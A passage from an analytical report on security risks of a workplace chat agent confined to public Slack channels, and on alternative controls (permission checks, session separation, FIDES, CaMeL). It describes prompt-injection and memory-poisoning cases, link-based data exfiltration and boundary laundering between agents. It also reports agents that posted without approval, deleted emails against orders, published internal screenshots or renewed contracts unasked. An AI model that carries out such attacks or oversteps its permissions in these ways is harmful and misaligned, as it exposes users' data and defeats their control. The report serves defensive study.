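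A phishing link can reach employees in the same way. The restriction makes these messages somewhat less convincing, because the agent cannot add details from a private contract or conversation. However, public channels contain project names, deadlines and colleagues' names, which may be enough to persuade an employee to click.

If the agent can edit the issue tracker, a planted instruction could make it close a report of a security flaw. The report would still exist, but engineers who look only at open issues would stop working on it.

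Code changes have more protection because Claude Tag normally submits them as draft pull requests, which a person has to accept before they take effect. An attacker would need the agent to write a harmful change and a reviewer to miss it.

People miss things in code written with an agent's help. GitGuardian found exposed credentials in 3.2 percent of the public commits (saved code changes) that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helped write in 2025, compared with 1.5 percent of all public commits. By December the rate for Claude Code had fallen to about that of people working alone. Many projects on public GitHub have no formal review, so a company with careful reviewers may do better. But these leaks were accidents, and an attacker would try to make a harmful change hard to spot.

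In Claude Tag, editing or deleting a planted message doesn't stop the agent if the message is in a thread where Claude is already active, because the change doesn't affect what Claude has received. Anthropic tells users to correct the instruction in a new reply or start a fresh thread.

### False notes that later sessions trust

Memory poisoning can make an attack last longer. The attacker gets the agent to store a false note in its memory so that the agent relies on it in later sessions, even though the original message is no longer in the model's context.

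Suppose the attacker tells the agent in a public channel to remember that suppliers must now send invoices through a new website, which the attacker controls. The agent saves this as a note for the whole workspace. A month later, a colleague in another channel asks where the florist should send an invoice. The agent reads the note and gives the address of the attacker's website. The colleague has never seen the original message, and a search of their own channel wouldn't find it.

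The attacker may not need to disguise the instruction. Anthropic lets anyone in a channel save or correct what Claude remembers by talking to it, and recommends explicitly asking Claude to remember instructions that should last. This is convenient for ordinary users, but Claude can't reliably tell whether someone announcing a new invoice website has the authority to do so.

An attacker could also do damage with a long, useless note. Anthropic advises users to keep notes short because long entries crowd out everything else. Useful instructions, such as a reminder to confirm bank details by phone, could then have less influence on the agent's answers.

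In Pluto's tests, a harmless fact passed word for word from one public channel to another. A false fact could spread the same way if Claude saved it, but the tests do not show how often Claude would save a suspicious one. Refusing obviously harmful instructions would not be enough to prevent this, because an attacker could choose a false claim that sounds routine, such as a change of website.

Removing Claude from the channel doesn't clear its memory. Anthropic keeps the channel's notes and scheduled jobs, and restores them if someone invites Claude back. An administrator can delete a channel's notes by removing the channel's settings page, but an owner has to deal with a false note in the workspace store separately.

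People can ask Claude what it remembers and correct mistakes, but someone has to think to ask and know that the invoice website is false. A company could reduce the risk by keeping payment instructions in a document that only the finance team can edit and having the agent check it each time. All 400 employees could still read the document, so this would be compatible with a public-only rule.

### How private material gets in anyway

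A public-only agent can't fetch a private message, but it can read one that someone pastes into a public channel. Suppose a lawyer tells Jordan in a direct message that the venue wants another £20,000 before it will sign. Jordan copies the message into #launch-week, which is public, and asks Claude to adjust the budget. Claude can now read the lawyer's message, and so can everyone else with access to the channel. Claude could also save the figure in its workspace notes, because Jordan posted it in a public channel.

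The restriction may have contributed to this leak. The company's agent works only from public sources, so Jordan had to bring the information to it. An agent that worked in a private channel with Jordan and the lawyer could have revised the budget there.

People can share more than they intend when they attach a file. Claude Tag can chart a spreadsheet posted in a thread, even if an administrator has connected no other tools. A manager who uploads a staffing plan to get a chart of team sizes may also share everyone's salary in another column. Even if the chart leaves out the salaries, anyone in the channel can open the spreadsheet, and the agent can find it again when someone asks about pay.

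Connected systems can bring in private data without anyone pasting it, as the contracts folder in Drive did. Slack, for example, includes information from connected sources such as Salesforce in Slackbot's answers and its wider search. An administrator would also have to limit those sources to records that every employee may see.

Sometimes the request itself is confidential. A manager who asks the agent in a public channel, "How much notice do we have to give Priya?" has told colleagues that Priya may be losing her job, even if the agent answers only from the public staff handbook.

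Restricting the agent still limits how much private material reaches it in these cases. Jordan pasted one message, whereas an agent with access to Jordan's direct messages could have read all of them. But nobody can verify from the agent's permissions alone that its context contains only material meant for the whole company, because Slack controls who can open the original message but not what people do with a copy.

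### The Meta incident of March 2026

In March 2026 an agent at Meta contributed to a serious data exposure with no attacker involved. The Information first reported the incident, based on internal messages and an incident report, and Meta confirmed that it happened.

A Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal forum. An engineer used one of the company's in-house agents to analyse the question, and the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours engineers could open systems containing sensitive company and user data that they had no permission to see.

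Meta treated the incident as "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. A spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled", and there was no evidence that anyone had taken advantage of the access. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* suggests that this may have been luck.

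In these accounts, the agent posted advice, which NDTV describes as incorrect, and a person with the necessary permissions acted on it. The agent did not break into the systems or release the data itself, though several headlines called it "rogue", which could give that impression. Engadget reports that Meta's internal investigation found other, unspecified causes, so the agent's post may not have been enough to cause the exposure.

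Limiting the agent to public channels would probably not have prevented this. The question was on a forum that employees could read, and none of the reports suggests that the agent needed private data to answer it. A stricter reading limit might even have made the advice worse if the correct procedure was in a restricted document.

Requiring the engineer's approval before the agent could post would have stopped this post, but the engineer could still have read the answer, believed it and passed it on. The post was labeled as AI-generated, and the employee followed its advice anyway. A second person checking the change before it took effect might have caught the mistake, regardless of who had suggested it.

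Other accidents show more clearly where a reading limit helps. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety lead in Meta's AI division, said an agent had deleted her emails despite clear instructions not to and had ignored her commands to stop. An agent limited to public channels could not have deleted them, because it would have had no access to her inbox.

Confining the agent to public channels would have done less at Amazon Web Services, where an agent's code changes contributed to a 13-hour outage of one tool in December 2025, according to The Decoder. Engadget treats the agent's involvement as apparently coincidental, so it is unclear how much the changes contributed. If they did contribute, the agent's ability to alter a working system mattered more than its ability to read private messages.

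## Can models now be trusted with private data without the restriction?

The main argument against confining an agent to public channels is that models are now good enough to make the restriction unnecessary. If an agent ignored planted instructions and told people only what they were entitled to know, a company could let it read private channels and have it do work that a public-only rule prevents.

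Boris Cherny of Anthropic made part of this argument in July 2026, when he called Claude Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a post (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked against the model in 129 browser scenarios, seven months after OpenAI conceded that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

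A company would need an agent to refuse planted instructions and also to keep confidences when nobody is attacking it. The evidence that models can do the second is weaker.

### How often planted instructions succeed

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to take over AI agents with planted text. It worked with several model developers and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies to turn the results into a benchmark. The version Anthropic used in September 2026 contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked on a range of models. In each scenario, an agent writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen, and the attacker tries to make it do something irreversible, such as sending out private data or making a payment.

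Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the chance of at least one attack working against the model was 0.1 percent with one attempt and 1.0 percent with 15. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from another company, at 9.2 percent with 15 attempts, and most of the rest fell between 24 and 53 percent. Fable 5.1's rate was 0.0 percent in the tool-use scenarios, which come closest to an agent's work in Slack.

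Claude Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. It matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), but it refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic compared.

This set of attacks is fixed, so a score depends on which ones Gray Swan collected. In July, The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 with 15 attempts. By September, Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rate for the same model was 4.8 percent. Anthropic had also changed how it ran the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

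OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) explains that the company trained a model, GPT-Red, to invent attacks because its latest models scored too well on the commonly used tests for those tests to tell them apart. In August 2026, GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's rules, worked on GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 percent of the time. But indirect attacks, which arrive in emails, web pages or tool results, worked 3.77 percent of the time on Sol, and 3.32 and 2.94 percent on two related models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

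GPT-6 Sol did slightly better in October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that it resisted 97.13 percent of indirect attacks, so about 2.9 percent succeeded. That figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.1 percent because OpenAI used its own test environments. Google has published less. Its model card for Gemini 3 gave no absolute rates, as VentureBeat noted in early 2026, so the Gray Swan result is a better guide to its models.

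A company also needs to know which model will read its private channels, since a product may hand routine steps to a cheaper model. Claude Haiku 5.5, a budget model Anthropic released in October 2026, largely matched Anthropic's best models against adaptive attackers, but it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*).

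None of these tests took place in a chat workspace. Pluto's did, but it was too small to give a rate.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Testing a defence only against fixed attacks can mislead badly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions designed new attacks for each defence, using automated search and human testers to revise those that failed. Against most of the 12 defences, more than 90 percent of these attacks succeeded.

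Developers have since begun to test their models against attackers that learn. Anthropic now warns that fixed datasets "can provide a false sense of security" and uses Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan later built a stronger version by training it for longer on more varied attacks.

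With its reasoning mode on, Opus 5 followed the planted instruction in 2.68 percent of attempts by the original Shade and 90.93 percent of attempts by the stronger one in the same scenarios. Anthropic's injection probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them, reduced the second figure to 18.21 percent, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

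Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 vary just as widely:

| Setting | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, tool use and computer use | Fixed attacks from competitions | 15 | 1.0% (at least one success) | Not tested |
| Coding | Original Shade | 200 | 9.26% of attempts | 2.05% of attempts |
| Coding | Stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% of attempts |
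| Computer use | Shade | 200 | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% of attempts |
| Browser | Fixed attacks developed against Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% of attempts | 0% of attempts |

The coding figures partly measure an older model, Opus 4.8. When a filter for cybersecurity topics blocks a request to Fable 5.1, Anthropic's software sends it to Opus 4.8 instead. This happened to about 64 percent of requests in the test with the stronger Shade, and every successful attack in that test was on Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed the planted instruction in none of them.

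This is strong evidence that the newest models resist injection well. But the filter didn't select requests at random, so the ones it left for Fable 5.1 may have been easier to resist. Customers also use the whole product, where the older model would sometimes handle private data.

Anthropic considers Shade a harsher test than real life, because a real attacker doesn't usually know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts attract attention. This is a fair point about a stranger who sends an email, but an employee has an easier task. They may be able to add the company's agent to a channel of their own, plant text there, ask a harmless question and watch what the agent does. They could revise the text many times before using it on a colleague, although the agent's logs would record these attempts.

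Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run a test using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. Willison reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's auto mode, which combines the injection probes with a filter on dangerous actions. This result does not rule out a small failure rate. If one attack in a thousand worked, and each attempt were independent of the others, all 720 would still fail about 49 percent of the time.

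Willison also described an attack he thought auto mode would struggle to catch. A software package includes an instruction to download some model files before running its tests, and the program that downloads them steals data. The instruction looks like ordinary setup, so the agent has little reason to refuse it.

### Why a low rate may not be enough

An attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

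1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In a chat workspace, an attacker can make many attempts with one message, because each session in which the agent reads it is another attempt. Shopify counted nearly 60,000 sessions with its agent in 30 days, so for an attacker to make 5,000 attempts in that time, the agent would have to read planted text in about one session in twelve. Few attackers could reach that number with a single message, but one who planted many, or got a false note into the agent's shared memory, might come closer.

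| Chance per attempt | After 100 attempts | After 5,000 attempts | Attempts needed for an even chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol, indirect attacks) | 95% | Over 99.9% | 24 |
| 0.1% (Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark) | 9.5% | 99.3% | About 690 |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 39% | About 6,900 |

A tenfold improvement in the model therefore means that an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts before a successful attack becomes more likely than not. That is valuable against an occasional attacker, but less reassuring if attackers can automate their work, as Cato's researchers did when they found ReLeak.

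The formula often exaggerates the risk because real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, when it operated a computer through its screen without safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts a 98 percent chance of at least one success within 20 attempts, but the actual figure was 78.6 percent after 200. The 17.8 percent is an average across scenarios in which the model is easily fooled and others in which it almost never is, and repeating an attack in the resistant ones achieves little. Similarly, the original Shade failed in all 200 attempts against Fable 5.1 in 9 of the 40 coding scenarios.

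Other departures from independence increase the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure raises p with each attempt. Attacks can also carry over from one model to another. The browser attacks that Anthropic developed against Opus 4.7 still sometimes worked on its later models when those models ran without safeguards. If thousands of companies use the same model, an attack that works at one may work at many of them in the same week. Each company might reasonably judge its own risk to be small even though the model's developer faces a serious incident.

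A successful injection also matters only if data can get out. Anthropic found that all the browser attacks that had worked were in low-severity scenarios. If p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and q is the share of successes that expose private data, the chance of at least one leak in n attempts is 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ. When p is 0.1 percent and q is 10 percent, the chance over 5,000 attempts is 39 percent, compared with 99.3 percent if every success exposed private data.

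A public-only rule reduces q to zero for private channels, however many attempts an attacker makes, except when someone has pasted private material into a public channel. Better refusals reduce p, but no developer has shown p to be zero.

### Disclosure without an attacker

An agent that resists every planted instruction can still put confidential information in the wrong place. In November 2026, the data security company Cyberhaven published a test of five AI models on simulated corporate publishing tasks. The agents had permission to publish externally, and they disclosed confidential information in 87 of 100 tasks, according to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026).

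The number isn't an estimate of how often agents leak secrets in ordinary work. It is a share of tasks that Cyberhaven designed, and a designer can put a secret and a good reason to publish it in every task. Cyberhaven also sells data loss prevention and AI security software, which its *Data Security For The Agentic Enterprise* advertises, so it benefits when companies worry about agents.

Even so, the test covers a kind of leak that injection scores leave out. An agent preparing a press release can leak information without following an attacker's command if it fails to notice that one of its source documents is confidential. A model trained to distrust instructions in documents may have learned nothing about which facts in those documents it should withhold.

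In 2026, the security company Glow discovered that coding agents had put over 13,000 internal images from some 300 organisations into public GitHub repositories. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that the images included billing records.

The developers had asked coding agents to change a program and show how it looked before and after. Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that GitHub's command-line program could add text to a pull request but couldn't attach a picture. A person would have dragged the image into a browser window, but the agents worked only with text commands, so they created new public repositories, uploaded the screenshots there and linked to them from the private pull requests.

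The developers saw the pictures they had asked for, so most had no reason to check where the files were. Glow found that 93 percent of the cases were in repositories under an employee's personal username, which a company's own checks would not cover. Tools that scan for leaked passwords read only text, so they missed whatever was visible in the images.

These agents needed the private material because they couldn't take a screenshot of an internal payments page without opening it. A limit on what they could read would have prevented the leak, but only by stopping them from doing the work. Other leaks would still have been possible, because an agent confined to public Slack channels can publish the company's internal conversations to the internet if it has a tool for doing so.

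Academic researchers have tested more directly whether models share information only with the right people. Many use the idea of contextual integrity, which holds that whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on who receives the information and for what purpose. For example, an employee's medical condition belongs in a message to the company's doctor but not in a reply to a colleague who asks why a deadline has moved.

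Huang and colleagues at Salesforce built a simulated customer database for *CRMArena-Pro* (2025). Along with ordinary tasks, they gave agents requests for information the agents should have withheld, such as customers' private details and internal company knowledge. The agents showed almost no awareness of confidentiality by default. Instructions to protect confidential information helped, but often made the agents worse at their other tasks. Salesforce sells agents for this kind of work, so it had no obvious reason to want an unflattering result.

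*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah et al., 2025) tested models with profiles of invented people, each containing more than 100 personal facts. A fact could be necessary for one task and inappropriate to reveal in another. Some models revealed up to 69 percent of the facts they should have withheld, and models that revealed fewer often achieved this by being less useful.

GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had a violation rate of 0.1 percent on a single task. Over 40 tasks, the rate rose to 9.6 percent. It reached 25.1 percent when the researchers ran each prompt five times, because the model revealed different facts on different runs. Small risks add up through ordinary use, much as they do through repeated attacks.

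Newer models have replaced those in both studies and may well show better judgement. A better model still needs information about who can read its reply. Jordan's agent may see 19 names in #launch-week and write for 19 people, even though all 400 employees can open the channel. Software can add that fact to the model's input, but it can't add everything a lawyer knows about which remarks would upset a supplier.

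### Which private data could a company risk?

Models have probably improved enough to be allowed into some private channels. Suppose a project team keeps its channel private mainly because its plans are unfinished, and the company estimates a 1 percent chance each year that an agent will leak them. If a leak would cost £5,000 in confusion and extra work, the expected loss is £50 a year, which is less than the value of an agent that saves the team an hour a month.

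Models also compare well with the people who might otherwise check their actions. Anthropic paid 1,053 people to use Claude Code and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6 percent refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of those commands. A company that rejects an agent because it sometimes makes mistakes should therefore consider how often its employees would catch them.

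The same arithmetic gives a different answer for a channel where lawyers discuss an acquisition. If a leak would cost £10 million, a 1 percent chance of one each year means an expected loss of £100,000 a year, and the company can't take leaked information back.

The 1 percent chance of a leak is also the least reliable number in the calculation. When Gray Swan improved its attacker, the success rate against Opus 5 rose about 34-fold without any change to the model. If the chance of a leak rose in proportion, the expected loss would rise from £50 to £1,700 for the project team, which the company could absorb, and from £100,000 to £3.4 million for the acquisition.

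Enforced limits can also fail. Claude's tool for fetching web pages was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so that an attacker couldn't get Claude to leak private data by putting it into a new address. In July 2026 Willison described Ayush Paul's discovery that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. He also obtained the user's home city and employer.

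Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by no longer letting the tool follow those links. A more persuasive message can't get around this, because the software blocks the request even if the model makes it. If Anthropic had only trained the model to distrust Paul's site, other attackers could still have tried a more convincing story.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which limits ChatGPT's outgoing network requests, is another enforced limit. OpenAI acknowledges that planted text can still affect ChatGPT's answers when the mode is on. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode was "not meant for everyone" because it makes ChatGPT less useful, but he recommended it to people whose position, work or data puts them at higher risk.

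## Which controls protect private data without shutting the agent out of it?

A company can let an agent read private data and still limit how that data is used. It can check the permissions of the person asking, keep untrusted text away from private data, label the data, restrict where the agent can send it, or have a person approve the agent's actions.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security teams, defines two terms that help compare these controls. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take, and the destinations it can send things to. Its effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with the company's controls in place.

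A public-only rule reduces what an agent can reach. Most alternatives leave private data within its reach and try to limit the harm, so they have to work even when an attacker's text and a confidential document are in the same context.

### Checking the asker's permissions as well as the channel's

Under permission intersection, the agent may read a source only if the source is attached to the channel and the requesting user has permission to open it.

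Suppose an administrator at the company of 400 attaches the contracts folder to the project team's private channel. The channel has 40 members, but only two, both lawyers, can open the folder themselves. Under Claude Tag's present design, all 40 can ask Claude about a contract. Permission intersection would limit this to the two lawyers. The other 38 could no longer use the agent's access to the folder, which would solve Hardy's confused deputy problem for direct requests.

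However, when one of the lawyers asks a question, all 40 people can still read the reply. To follow the audience rule, the software would have to use only data that everyone who can read the channel is allowed to see.

Permission intersection does little against prompt injection, because the agent follows an attacker's planted text in another user's session, with that user's permissions. The developer's request in the Slack AI case would have passed the check.

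The check also needs a person making the request, which a scheduled job doesn't have. If Jordan starts a task and Sam adds to it, a strict check would limit the agent to C ∩ P(Jordan) ∩ P(Sam), so Sam's helpful comment could make the task fail halfway through. The company would also have to match each employee's Slack account to their account in every connected system.

Anthropic announced just-in-time credential grants along with the check it plans for Claude Tag. The grants would let a user approve one sensitive action without permanently widening the agent's access. Neither feature appears to have shipped by the start of December. Anthropic's documentation still states that what Claude can do in a channel "never changes based on who asked". Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) list neither feature up to 12 November, although an entry for 5 November mentions unspecified "additional access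 controls" for Enterprise plans. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises companies to set up access as if the check did not exist.

A company might try to check access in its own systems. Claude Tag can prove its identity to those systems with a signed token that lasts 10 minutes, and the company's software then decides what the agent may do. But according to Anthropic, the token's subject identifies the organisation and the agent, not the person who made the request, so the software would have to get that person's identity from another source.

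Personal connectors are the closest thing Claude Tag users now have to a one-time grant. However, Anthropic lets people turn this into a standing grant by saving their answer to Claude's prompt for future requests in every channel, after which Claude starts without asking.

An agent with the correct permissions can still take an action that isn't part of its task. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and pays to renew it. The vendor and the amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract. OpenAI recommends short-lived credentials that cover only the current task. In Jordan's case, that could mean a credential for the venue contract instead of the whole folder.

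### Keeping untrusted text and private data apart

Meta's Rule of Two applies to a single session, so a company can split a task between two sessions. The first reads the public channels and lists what is still open for the launch. The second starts with an empty context in the legal channel and reads only contracts. If the company also turns off public search in that channel, a message planted in a public channel can't reach the second session directly.

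The weak point is whatever passes between the sessions. If the second session reads a summary the first one wrote, the summary can carry an attacker's instruction. Shared memory creates the same problem. To avoid this, a lawyer could type the question from scratch, or software could pass on only data too limited to contain an instruction, such as a list of contract numbers.

Meta also allows a single session to change what it can do partway through, as long as the change goes in one direction. Meta gives only a short example, in which an agent browses the internet and then loses the ability to communicate when it accesses internal systems. For Jordan's agent, the sequence might be:

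1. The agent reads public channels and web pages, with no access to private sources.
2. Software disconnects every tool that can post messages, fetch web pages or change records.
3. Software connects the private source.
4. The agent shows its answer to the person asking, and the session ends.

The switch removes the agent's ability to send data out before the agent can read anything private. Software must never reverse the switch in the same session, because the private data would still be in the agent's context when the web connection came back.

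The software would also have to remove links and images from the answer, because they could still carry data out. The planted text is still in the context and could make the answer false. For example, a lawyer might read that the venue has accepted new terms when it hasn't.

This control hinders tasks that combine sources and then share the result. Jordan's agent could compare the public launch plan with the private contract, but it could not post the finished report in #launch-week. Jordan would have to decide what to leave out and post the rest himself.

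### Labelling data and checking each action

Session separation removes whole groups of tools at once, while information-flow control allows or blocks each action based on labels on everything the agent has read. Costa and colleagues built one such information-flow system, FIDES, at Microsoft in 2025.

Each item has a label with two parts, a trust level t and a set R of people who may read it. The procedure is:

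1. The session starts with the user's request, which the software treats as trusted and places no limit on who may read it.
2. When a tool returns an item labelled (t′, R′), the software changes the context's label from (t, R) to (the lower of t and t′, R ∩ R′).
3. Whatever the model writes next gets the context's label.
4. Before each tool call, the software makes two checks. If the call sends information to an audience A, then A ⊆ R must hold. If the call is consequential, such as editing a record, t must be "trusted".
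5. If either check fails, the software blocks the call and tells the model, which can try another way.

The check on readers is the audience rule again, a version of Bell and LaPadula's "no write down" rule. The check on trust resembles Biba's low-water-mark policy.

#### One public message and one private document

Suppose a lawyer asks in the six-person legal channel whether the date in the venue contract matches the one in #launch-week. The agent reads one public message, which any of the 400 members could have written, and one contract, which only the six lawyers may read or edit. The label changes as it goes:

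| What the context contains | Trust | Who may read the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lawyer's request | Trusted | No limit |
| The request and the public message | Untrusted | 400 members |
| The request, the message and the contract | Untrusted | 6 lawyers |

The software then checks each action against the last row:

| Action | Readers | Trust | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply in the legal channel | All 6 may read every source | Not required | Allowed |
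| Post the answer in #launch-week | 394 of the 400 may not read the contract | Not required | Blocked |
| Change the date in the contract | All 6 may read every source | The public message is untrusted | Blocked |
| Send the price to an outside website | The website's owner may not read the contract | Not required | Blocked |

If the agent had read only the contract, it could have edited it. If it had read only the public message, it could have replied to all 400 members but not edited anything important. A public-only agent is always in the second position, so adding the trust check would stop it from acting on a false message.

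A company can adopt one check without the other. With only the check on readers, planted text can still influence the agent, but the agent cannot send labelled data to people who aren't allowed to read it. With only the check on trust, the agent can share private data as long as nothing untrusted has influenced it. Costa and colleagues suggest that such a disclosure is probably intentional.

Labels are useful only if they are correct. When Jordan pastes a lawyer's message into #launch-week, the software labels it as readable by 400 people because the channel is public. Under that label, the agent may repeat the message to the whole company.

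Strict labels also accumulate, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a "label explosion" in which every item ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything. The checks will stop an agent even when it has a good reason to follow outside documentation or release part of a sensitive file. The paper proposes softer labels that estimate how much information an output carries from each source, and more trust in text with a verified author, such as signed documentation. Both would allow tasks that strict labels block, but an estimate of leaked information gives a weaker guarantee than a ban.

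### How FIDES hides text from the model

In step 2, one untrusted email lowers the trust level of everything that follows. FIDES avoids much of this by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context.

When a tool returns something that would change the label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can ask to send the variable's contents to someone without reading them. If the text needs a summary, FIDES passes it to a second, quarantined model that has no tools, then stores the summary in another variable with a label based on its sources. Planted text can still spoil the summary, but it can't affect which tools the main model calls. Willison had proposed this division as the Dual LLM pattern.

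Some tasks depend on what the text contains, such as creating a calendar event only if an email requests a meeting. FIDES can have the quarantined model answer yes or no and pass only that answer to the main model. An attacker who controls the email can choose the answer but can't use it to pass an instruction to the main model.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks in four simulated environments while attackers plant instructions. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent without checks followed 152 planted instructions, while FIDES followed 21 without its checks and none with them. The benchmark's automatic scoring still counted three successful attacks on FIDES with checks, but the researchers judged these to be mistakes or actions that their policy permitted.

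The result of zero depended partly on the labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real company has no list of the fields attackers will use, and an attack through a field it wrongly trusts would pass the check.

The protection also reduced the number of tasks that the agents completed. These are the percentages when nobody was attacking:

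| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed an average of 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks. A company that now runs an agent without checks would care more about the first and last columns, between which the average completion rate across the four environments falls from about 84 percent to 50 percent. In the Slack environment, the number of completed tasks falls by nearly half.

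Some of that loss comes from the model and some from the rule. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, used the variables better than GPT-4o and raised FIDES's score in the travel environment from 41 to 68 percent. But about 43 percent of the Slack tasks required the agent to decide what to do based on what it read. If a task is to read a file and follow the instructions in it, the checks are designed to block it.

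FIDES also leaves a gap in secrecy. An agent could post one of two harmless public messages depending on whether a secret contract is signed. Neither message contains anything from the contract, but anyone who knows the rule can work out whether it is signed. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because a stricter rule would forbid almost every public action after a private read. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents and the information they pass on, warns that such leaks can be made efficient. On Ayush Paul's website, Claude similarly spelled out a name through its choice of links.

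### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

CaMeL (Google DeepMind, 2025) also uses two models, but the main one plans the steps before the agent reads anything untrusted. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

Suppose Jordan asks the agent to summarise the open launch threads and send the summary to Priya. The planning model receives only Jordan's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a Python program that fetches the threads, has the quarantined model summarise them and sends the result to Priya. Special software then runs the program, records where each value came from and checks the company's policies before each tool call.

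If a message in one thread contains an instruction to email the summary to an outsider, the program won't send it, because it has no step for sending email. Planted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a new one. A policy can then check whether Priya may read every thread that went into the summary.

The planning model writes code for data it hasn't seen, so developers must describe each tool's output format in advance. The planted message can still change the summary.

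*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested ten defences on five models against an attacker that revised its text after each failure. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL's effect on task success changes with newer models, using a benchmark of 112 professional tasks in which one agent delegates work to four specialists. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models write better programs, so the loss is likely to keep shrinking.

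CaMeL's benefit is harder to measure on those models. In a second benchmark, with 949 attacks per model, planted text succeeded without CaMeL in 36.1 percent of cases on GPT-4.1, an older model, 1.5 percent on Fable 5 and none on GPT-5.5. Against these attacks, a company using GPT-5.5 with CaMeL would complete fewer tasks and gain no protection. But the benchmark used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the zero as general immunity. CaMeL's limit on new steps applies however persuasive the planted text is.

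#### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its protection can fail when agents delegate to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants' details to Julie on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database.

The first agent fetched the records without acting on the attacker's instruction. The coordinating agent had them summarised, again without acting on the instruction, and then wrote to the third agent, "Send this summary to Julie", followed by the summary. The third agent treated the whole message as a request from its user. Its planning model read the attacker's instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

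The researchers call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next. A company that separates sessions faces the same danger if one session writes the instructions for another.

Multi-CaMeL gives each message between agents two parts. One contains instructions, which the software prevents from depending on anything a tool returned. The other contains data that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. Across the five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. The extra protection lowered performance on the professional tasks by another 3.2 percentage points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

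These tests included no policies on where data could go. The results therefore show that attackers could not add steps to the agents' plans, but they do not show that private data stayed with the right people.

#### Other successors and first deployments

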